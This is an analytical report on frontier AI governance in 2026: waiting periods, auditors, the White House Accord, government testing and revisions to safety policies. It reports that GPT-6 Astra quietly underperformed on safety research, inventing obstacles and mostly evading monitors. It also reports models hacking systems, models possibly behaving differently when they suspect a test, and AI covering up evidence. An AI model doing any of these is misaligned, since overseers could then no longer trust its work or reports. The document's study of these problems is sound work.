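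Anthropic's wording is stricter here because it covers each model that advances the frontier, even if the advance isn't significant. But frequent upgrades weaken this version too. If Anthropic finished a slightly better model every week, its researchers would always be using one from about two weeks earlier, so the loss to research would be small. Lifland's estimates assume that a wait applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Gaps in the rule would shorten the delay further.

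According to annawang's post, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested a longer lag, allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Models improve a lot in nine months, so researchers could not work around the rule by using last month's version.

A waiting period would also give companies a strong reason to look for other ways around it. SB 27 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models below that limit. They argue that, because training methods improve so quickly, a new model just under the limit can probably outperform the larger, older models that a company could still use during a wait of several months. The company could then do its research with new small models and never have to wait. Anthropic's rule has no size limit, but a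 small model that excelled only at writing training code might not count as advancing the frontier.

A developer could also get help from its customers during the waiting period. SB 27 allows it to sell them the new model in that time, so a start-up could use the model for AI research from the first day. Lifland and colleagues fear that the results would reach the developer. Anthropic's promise has the same limitation, since it restricts only Anthropic's own use of the model.

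### Work that counts as safety research

The exemption for safety work is a reasonable way to give safety a head start. For two weeks, alignment and security researchers use the company's best model while capabilities researchers use the previous one. But much research improves both safety and capabilities. In 2017 Amodei was among the researchers who developed a method of training AI from human feedback, partly so that it would do what people wanted. The same method later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Similarly, stopping a model from cheating on its coding tasks is safety research that also makes the model a better programmer.

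Anthropic's wording depends on what the research is "aimed at", so a project with a safety purpose would qualify even if it made the next model more capable. Amodei's legal version bars *using* the model to enhance future ones, which could cover the same project. SB 27 goes further and bars developers from using the model's output to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes. Lifland and colleagues like this definition but think it may be too vague to enforce.

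*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a dividing line between capabilities research and other research, for use with a log of each company's computing work. A log helps with the clear cases, but the developer would still have to decide how to label the cheating project, and during a waiting period it would have a reason to label the project safety research.

A new model may also put less effort into safety research than into other work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities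 research. The model did not disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

If a model behaved this way during Anthropic's wait, the company would be using it only for the kind of work it did worse, and might not know that it was doing worse. Two weeks of exempted safety research would then produce less than the company would expect from the model's scores on ordinary tasks. More seriously, a team might drop a promising safety method because the model had reported an obstacle that didn't exist.

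The result is not enough to reject the exemption, though. It concerns one OpenAI model, and Claude models may behave differently. The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Astra may do better at safety work that raises no such doubts, such as repairing security flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so it might be more dependable for the sensitive tasks.

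The finding suggests that reviewers could use the first days of a waiting period to run the same matched comparison on each new model before relying on it for safety research. They would need to test the finished model, because OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning and could not establish exactly why.

### Whether other developers have followed

As of early December 2026, no other frontier developer appears to have adopted a comparable rule. Parekh believes that Amodei's speed limit is the first such proposal from the head of a frontier developer. On the day Amodei published it, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A waiting period instead limits how soon each model can help build the next.

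The closest existing measures depend on test results instead of time. OpenAI's alignment evaluation can block internal use of models like Astra, and Google DeepMind requires a safety review before large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. A company could finish either review in a few days if the results looked good. annawang's proposal requires safety testing and sets a minimum time for it.

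A company that waits alone also loses time that its rivals do not. If a new model doubles the pace of development, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back 30 days on each new model, or a third of a three-month lead, while its present 14-day wait sets it back a week. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to competition and pressure from investors. Häggström rejects this as an excuse, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Amodei does not accept that Anthropic is on such a course, because he believes that developers can build AI safely.

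## Checks by embedded evaluators, auditors, boards and governments

Anthropic's 14-day wait has a definite length, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company keeps to it. If a researcher used a new model on the ninth day to improve the training code for the next one, the public would probably never find out. The same is true of most internal precautions, so their value depends largely on who else can check them.

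Evaluators working inside an AI company, auditors it hires, committees of its board and government testers can all check its safety precautions. At present, only the board has the formal power to stop the company's work, and it is also the closest of the four to management.

### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators whom Amodei promised in September had started work at Anthropic by November. Their job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess alignment, both in the finished models and in how Anthropic trains them. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to host embedded evaluators too.

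An evaluator with access to the training process might have made a difference at OpenAI. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff let a hacking test continue after an alert. An evaluator who tests only finished models would not see this happen. An embedded evaluator could have asked why nobody was stopping the test, though the staff on call might have given the same answer they gave their colleagues.

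Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, as an example of a suitable evaluator. METR already does several kinds of outside review. For example, it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and published a summary on 26 June 2026. The Hugging Face incident began twelve days later. A pre-release evaluation examines a model, but this failure lay largely in the environment around the two models involved, one of which was never intended for release. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before they are deployed.

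METR's more recent work addresses the problem more directly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October, it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses. Together they took only nine person-weeks, which suggests that developers' monitoring still has flaws that outside researchers can find fairly quickly.

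METR does not depend on fees from the companies it checks. In the six months to August, it raised about $71 million in funding commitments. Covering six developers all year as thoroughly as it studied Anthropic's pace in the autumn would take about fifteen people, which METR could probably afford. Getting the companies to agree to this, and settling the terms, is harder.

The terms matter most for publication. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, and it reviewed non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies. It then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used. Anthropic had a similar right over the study of its pace and made heavy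 use of that right.

Companies have good reason to be careful, because an evaluator who works with several developers holds confidential information from each of them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Redaction does less damage if the evaluator can still publish its conclusion and say how much the company removed, as METR did in the Anthropic study. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a report is missing a few trade secrets or its main finding.

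Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. American bank supervisors also keep most of what they find confidential, but the public can tolerate this because the supervisors can act on what they learn. They work for the government, the law entitles them to see the bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. Anthropic's evaluators have no such powers, so if the company disagrees with them and withholds the evidence, they can only try to persuade it or leave and say why.

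Regulators with legal power don't always act either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Fed's own review. They had noticed many of the problems but were slow to make the bank fix them. Anthropic could guard against this by promising to fix each problem its evaluators report within, say, 30 days, or to explain publicly why it had not.

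### The White House Accord

Promising to use external auditors became common on 29 September 2026, when six companies signed a short document with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which quotes most of the text, gives the title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign.

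Each company undertakes to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models "during training and deployment around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.

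3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing from outside.

4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The first layer is broader than many earlier promises because it covers training, so a break-in during an internal test would count as a failure. Much of the rest was not new. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of these practices and that such controls do not always work, as OpenAI found in July.

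The weakest phrase in the Accord is "operating as intended", because the company decides what it intends. Before July, OpenAI had chosen not to monitor some runs in which its models used tools. An auditor who asked only whether the monitoring operated as intended could have passed it, since nobody had intended to cover those runs. A useful audit would also have to assess whether the controls are sufficient for the danger, and the Accord does not call for that.

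#### Who counts as independent

The Accord does not define independence, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the Accord names no auditors. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and would normally pay that auditor. An accountancy firm, METR or a start-up that hopes to sell the company other services might all qualify.

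An auditor who depends on a client's goodwill is tempted to overlook problems, so financial auditing has rules to limit that dependence. The auditor of an American listed company may not own its shares or sell it most kinds of consulting, and the partner in charge must hand the audit to someone else after five years. The temptation could be stronger in AI, where a handful of developers would be the whole market and losing one of them might put an auditing firm out of business.

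Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the Accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Schellman would gain from a rule that only accredited firms could do the audits, but the question is reasonable because, without accreditation, a developer could shop around for the most lenient auditor and still meet the wording of the Accord.

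Trump seemed to doubt that outsiders could do much. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he told reporters it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". He is right that few people have the skills. But in the exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two people found new weaknesses in three weeks, so the difficulty is no reason to skip the audit.

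#### How much proof is enough

An auditor cannot check everything, so it examines a sample. The size of the sample determines what a clean result means. Suppose a company promises to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools, and in fact misses 2% of them. An auditor who checks *n* runs at random finds no gap with probability

0.98ⁿ.

The company would have about a 60% chance of passing an audit of 25 runs and about a 5% chance of passing one of 150. If it passed, either auditor could truthfully report testing a random sample and finding no exceptions. Since the Accord sets no standard of proof, the smaller audit satisfies it just as well.

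There is also no agreed list of things to test. Deutscher mentions one candidate, a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large American firms. Such executives mostly buy AI products, so their main concern is presumably how those products behave at work. An audit of a frontier developer would also have to establish, for example, whether a partly trained model can reach the internet. The White House says that representatives of the six companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which puts the companies being audited in charge of the standards for their own audits.

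#### What happens to a company that ignores it

Duball reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who use AI for harm. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies and would be the obvious federal agency to act if a developer advertised an independent audit that had never taken place.

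Ordinary law still applies when a model does damage. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs allege that the company violated the state's law against computer fraud and that the models' autonomy is no excuse. The case may do more than the Accord to make developers careful, but OpenAI would have faced it whether or not it had signed.

Supporters of the Accord mostly defend it as a beginning, as Zuckerberg did when he spoke to reporters after the signing. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves questions unanswered.

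### The December deadlines

The original text had no dates. On 3 December, the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
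| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since whether a company has an auditor on December 31 is a yes-or-no question. The order is odd, though, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they would need to audit against. They could spend January commenting on drafts, but auditors who help write a standard end up checking their own work.

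Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep all five promises with a new team, a signed contract, a roadmap, a set of internal rules and one meeting, before any outsider had tested a control. A deadline for completing the first audit, and a promise to publish at least its conclusion, would have been more useful than the other five deadlines combined.

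### What a board committee can stop

Directors could see more than any other checker because they can ask for whatever records they want, but most serve part-time and rely on what staff and auditors send them. The company pays them, often partly in shares, so they gain when its products sell. Under the Accord, the committee receives reports, but nobody is required to publish them.

A board can also dismiss the chief executive, which no auditor or evaluator can do. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board clearly had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it could not enforce its decision when employees and investors both opposed it.

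Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him. The "independent" committee that the Accord promises could warn him and record its objections, but it could hardly resist him for long.

A narrower power would be easier to use. For example, the company's rules could require the committee's written approval before a paused training run restarts. Refusing to sign is a much smaller step than firing a chief executive, and it would not set off a revolt. It would also leave a record that evaluators could look up.

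### Government tests before release

The US government has for some years tested unreleased models under agreements with their developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first of these, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

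On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that built a wider framework on this practice, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days with an advanced model before release. Mondaq (2026) calls the order a marked departure for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) instead stresses continuity with the 2023 pledges, in which developers had also promised tests before release, and says the emphasis has moved to cybersecurity and national security. Both descriptions fit, but the emphasis matters because testers looking for hacking ability may miss a model that quietly does poor work on safety research.

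Taxpayers fund the government's testers, so they don't have the auditors' conflict of interest. But outsiders know little about what the testers may see or publish. Officials discussed the review framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August, and SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that there was no plan to make the details public. Fortune (2026) describes some reported details: submitted models would be kept in high-security environments, access to them would be logged in detail, and the company's own employees could use them only in limited ways during the 30 days.

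The limit on employees would be a significant precaution if it is in the framework. During most government testing, a company can still use its model internally. Under this rule, the review would also act as a short waiting period, longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. The rule would need an exception for the engineers who have to fix the problems testers find, because keeping them out could backfire.

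A review just before release still comes late. Anthropic's partners received Mythos in April, so a 30-day review would have started in early March, when some Anthropic staff could already have been working with the model for weeks.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that a process for reviewing frontier AI must be public and that the government should develop it openly. Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. But these risks do not justify secrecy about which models qualify, who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly.

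According to Fortune, smaller developers that work with open weights do not know whether they can submit their models for testing under the framework, and some worry that customers will move to closed models that look "government-approved". Excluding open models would also be bad for safety. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall their weights once they have been downloaded.

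The government cannot use this framework to stop a release. A developer can decline to take part, or can launch on the thirty-first day regardless of what the testers found. Only proposals for mandatory testing would change that. Officials still have informal influence, since few companies would want to explain to the White House why they had ignored a national security warning.

Britain's AI Security Institute works in a similar way. It is a publicly funded government body. Developers give it early access to models voluntarily, and it cannot block a launch. It publishes findings under its own name, including awkward ones such as the Mythos model's invented online identities. This makes its reviews more useful to outside readers than confidential reviews of the same quality.

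### When a model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even believing it would not prove that the model changed its behaviour. A careful employee who received a strange request might also wonder whether it was a test and still do the right thing. But testers want to know how the model acts when it thinks the stakes are real, and in nearly all of these cases it had at least considered that they might not be.

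If testers run 500 trials and see no bad behaviour, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.6%, provided every trial is good evidence. But if the model mentions a possible test in 96% of the trials, only 20 trials have no such mention. Those 20 alone are consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. The other 480 still provide some evidence, but nobody knows how much.

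Even the 20 can't be fully relied on, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explains why this problem grew as models learned to reason at length. A model that answers at once has little room to work out why someone is asking, but one that first produces 20,000 tokens of reasoning may well recognise a METR test it has read about online and consider what a good result would lead to. If the developer hides that reasoning, an outside evaluator can't see whether this happened, which is a strong reason for the access to chains of thought that four companies gave METR.

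Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal signals that seemed to represent this suspicion, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. The technique is crude, because suppressing one signal can disturb others.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. In Anthropic's hacking tests, its models attacked real systems partly because they thought the systems were simulated. A model that treats most situations as possible tests may behave unusually well when it thinks someone is grading its honesty, but unusually recklessly when it thinks the targets are fake. Test results could therefore make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, and testers couldn't tell which from a better score.

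More realistic tests help, but a capable model may keep finding clues that the testers missed. Watching real work gives better evidence because nobody has staged it. Embedded evaluators have an advantage here over government testers, who usually see a model for a few weeks in an artificial setting. If Anthropic lets them read the records of its internal agents, they can look for bad behaviour in thousands of ordinary tasks. But a model doing real work may rarely meet the kind of temptation that a test can create on purpose.

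### How to confirm a delayed training run

Checking a company's promises about its own conduct does not depend on how a model behaves under observation. To confirm Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January at the earliest, for example, a checker would need to establish that the run had not started and that it would otherwise have started in November. Records would help establish both.

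| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing logs | Which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips | The company might leave out rented chips or give the run another name |
| Cloud invoices and power bills | Whether the logs cover all of the company's computing | Other work may fill the idle chips, so total use need not fall |
| Saved checkpoints | When the first version of the new model appeared | Someone can change the date on a file |
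| Training schedules from before the decision | When the company had planned to start | Early plans are often too optimistic |
| Minutes and messages about the decision | Why the start moved and what has to improve first | People write more carefully when they expect a reader |
| Separate interviews with staff | Whether the team was ready in November, and what it did instead | Employees may own shares or fear for their jobs |
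| Records of security and alignment work | What the company did with the time | Some of the work might have happened anyway |

The logs are the strongest evidence that the run did not start, because a large pretraining run is hard to hide. Suppose the run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or nine million chip-days. Hiding it on 5,000 chips labelled as small experiments would take 1,800 days, or almost five years. A much faster run would need many more chips, which a checker with complete logs would notice. The checker uses invoices and power bills to establish that the logs are complete.

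It is harder to show that the company gave anything up. Suppose a developer had planned to start a run on 20 November and moved the date to 4 January, a delay of 45 days. If the chips for the run were not due to arrive until 14 December, the decision delayed the run by only 21 days, and the supplier caused the rest. The company's announcement would be the same in both cases. Evaluators could tell the difference only from the old schedules, the delivery records and the engineers, who would be more likely to speak freely without a manager in the room.

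The checker also has to protect the records from AI agents, which now monitor many training runs and write much of the code that produces the logs. In October, METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour and urged developers to treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security. For a delayed run, an evaluator could ask for daily copies of the logs, kept in storage that neither the agents nor the research staff can edit. Filing fingerprints of the checkpoints at the same time would prevent anyone from changing the checkpoints' dates later.

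An embedded evaluator is by far the best placed of the four to look into the delay. METR's study of Anthropic's pace already used internal records and staff interviews, but it finished in October, before the run was due to begin. Government testers have nothing to examine until a model exists. An auditor under the Accord would look into the delay only if Anthropic counted it among its controls, and a board committee would have to send someone else to collect the evidence.

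The public would not need to see any of these records. An evaluator could state in one sentence that it had examined the logs for all of Anthropic's computing and that no pretraining run above a certain size had started between two dates. This would reveal almost nothing about how Anthropic trains its models.

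## How promises are revised and whether they are kept

An evaluator can check a company's conduct only against the promise in force at the time. The company can usually change that promise on its own, so it may be able to avoid breaking its promises by revising them often. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

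### How a promise weakens without a breach

On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard by changing a footnote about which thieves it had to stop. Previously, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes every employee who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights, so the standard no longer covers the people best placed to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the danger from models under this standard came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That is a reasonable view of the weapons risk, but someone told only that Anthropic had met its standard would not know that the company had just relaxed it.

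A company can also redefine a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic set its threshold for automated AI research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. In April, Anthropic said it meant twice the progress, which is harder to achieve. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and improve their algorithms threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the overall pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI doubled only the pace of algorithmic progress, the gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), which equals one and a half normal years of progress and falls short of the threshold.

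In July, Anthropic added that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when progress would be dramatically slower without AI. By then, the threshold was also easier to cross because it had a second trigger, which covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost. Anthropic's firmest remaining promises, on delays and outside review, apply only to models past this threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, which is so close to a doubling that the threshold's wording could determine whether a model crosses it.

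The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons changed in May 2026. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping, for example, a moderately well-funded team to make something far more destructive than COVID-19. The new threshold is stricter about capability, since the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, but looser about harm, which need only be comparable to COVID-19. When Anthropic judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the new threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the model would have crossed the old one.

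In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do. The commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" but did not define "current". If it meant July 2023, the commitments soon applied to almost every major model. If it meant the frontier at the time of each release, a company in second place could release one model after another without any of them being covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the White House changed the scope when eight more companies signed in September, comparing each model with the most advanced one its own developer had produced.

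Finally, a company can miss a deadline without saying so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month and said it would publish a final version within three months. It missed that deadline without an announcement and published the final version in August.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

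Anthropic's central promise used to be "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* on 24 February 2026.

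| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | "We will pause training" if a model in pretraining matches one that needs stronger security, until that security is in place | Anthropic will delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | Requires at least enough security to stop thieves working for a state | Anthropic plans security research, full logs of its AI development and alignment tests; security against states is a recommendation for the whole industry |
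| Weapons beyond the known ones | Anthropic expects to need a higher standard of safeguards, which it has not yet defined | Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses |
| Publication | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |
| Outside review | A roughly yearly check that Anthropic followed its own procedures | The same check, plus public reviews of some risk reports |

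The first duty to delay applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could dramatically accelerate research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match those competitors' safeguards before going on. Neither duty applies in a close race with one careless competitor. Anthropic would lose most by pausing in that situation, which is also the one it is most likely to face, since Amodei puts the gaps between the leading American companies at a few months.

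The old promise also had an exception. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. But the default was still to stop, whereas Anthropic now continues by default and does not have to stop without evidence about its competitors.

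Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published with the new policy. It said its tests had been less decisive than it expected. In biology, even a laboratory trial left the risk unclear, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such ambiguous results persuaded few. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

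These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

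Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong.

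The timing partly supports the critics. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic could meet that threshold's requirements and was already publishing the kind of risk analysis it called for. The next threshold would have required security against states. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. That is more honest than ignoring a rule once it applies, but it also means that Anthropic withdrew the most demanding part of its promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it.

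Anthropic's later actions don't fully fit either side's account. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the policy now adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing when it has no duty to. In November, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, Johnson reports, was prepared to wait longer. The delay counts against the prediction that safety would never interfere with business, though six weeks is much shorter than the pause the old policy could have required.

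### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

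The clause was one of the most criticized parts of the new framework. Fortune (2025) sought comment from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The usual worry about such clauses is a race to the bottom, which the fourth condition is meant to prevent but only partly does. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 4, OpenAI is allowed to go down to 5. It would still be more careful than the rival, but its safeguards would be half as good as before, and the least careful developer would have determined how far they could fall.

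The third condition is weaker than it sounds, because once a dangerous model is on the market, OpenAI can argue that a second one adds little risk. This is often true of misuse, since a criminal who can already get help from the rival's model gains little from another. It is much less true of loss of control, since each model can go wrong separately. If each model had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%, about twice the risk from one model. Anthropic's old footnote relied on the same argument, that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small, and had the same weakness.

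OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's new policy in one respect, because OpenAI has to announce that it is using the clause. It does not appear to have made such an announcement by early December 2026. That is a mildly good sign, but the framework ordinarily requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, a standard loose enough that OpenAI may never need the exception.

### How researchers grade the companies

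The academic study of the eight White House commitments from 2023 turned them into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies, the original 15 signatories and Apple, which signed in 2024. It counted only behaviour the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

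A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protections in their rubric. The company may still have protected its weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so disclosure is a poorer guide to conduct for this commitment than for any other. Still, the companies had promised these protections publicly, and without evidence the public cannot tell whether they kept the promise. A short statement from an outside security auditor would have helped without revealing much to an attacker.

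The Seoul commitments of 2024 were worded more firmly. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 with published frameworks in 2025, so eight of the 20 had not kept the easiest promise, which was to publish one. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the French nonprofit SaferAI, graded those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria from other high-risk industries. It gave them scores between 8% and 35% and found that few companies had said at what level of capability they would pause development.

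Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for cases where a competitor is careless. Anthropic could reply that each company sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk and may consider the rest of the industry when doing so. The Seoul wording probably allows that, but on this reading the firmest sentence in the commitments requires little of any company.

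The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators. A panel of experts awards the grades using public information and the companies' survey answers. The table gives the results for the five companies whose frameworks this report has compared.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
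|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |

The "existential safety" grade measures how well a company has prepared to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. All nine companies got a lower grade for this than for sharing information. None of the Chinese or European companies got better than a D- overall.

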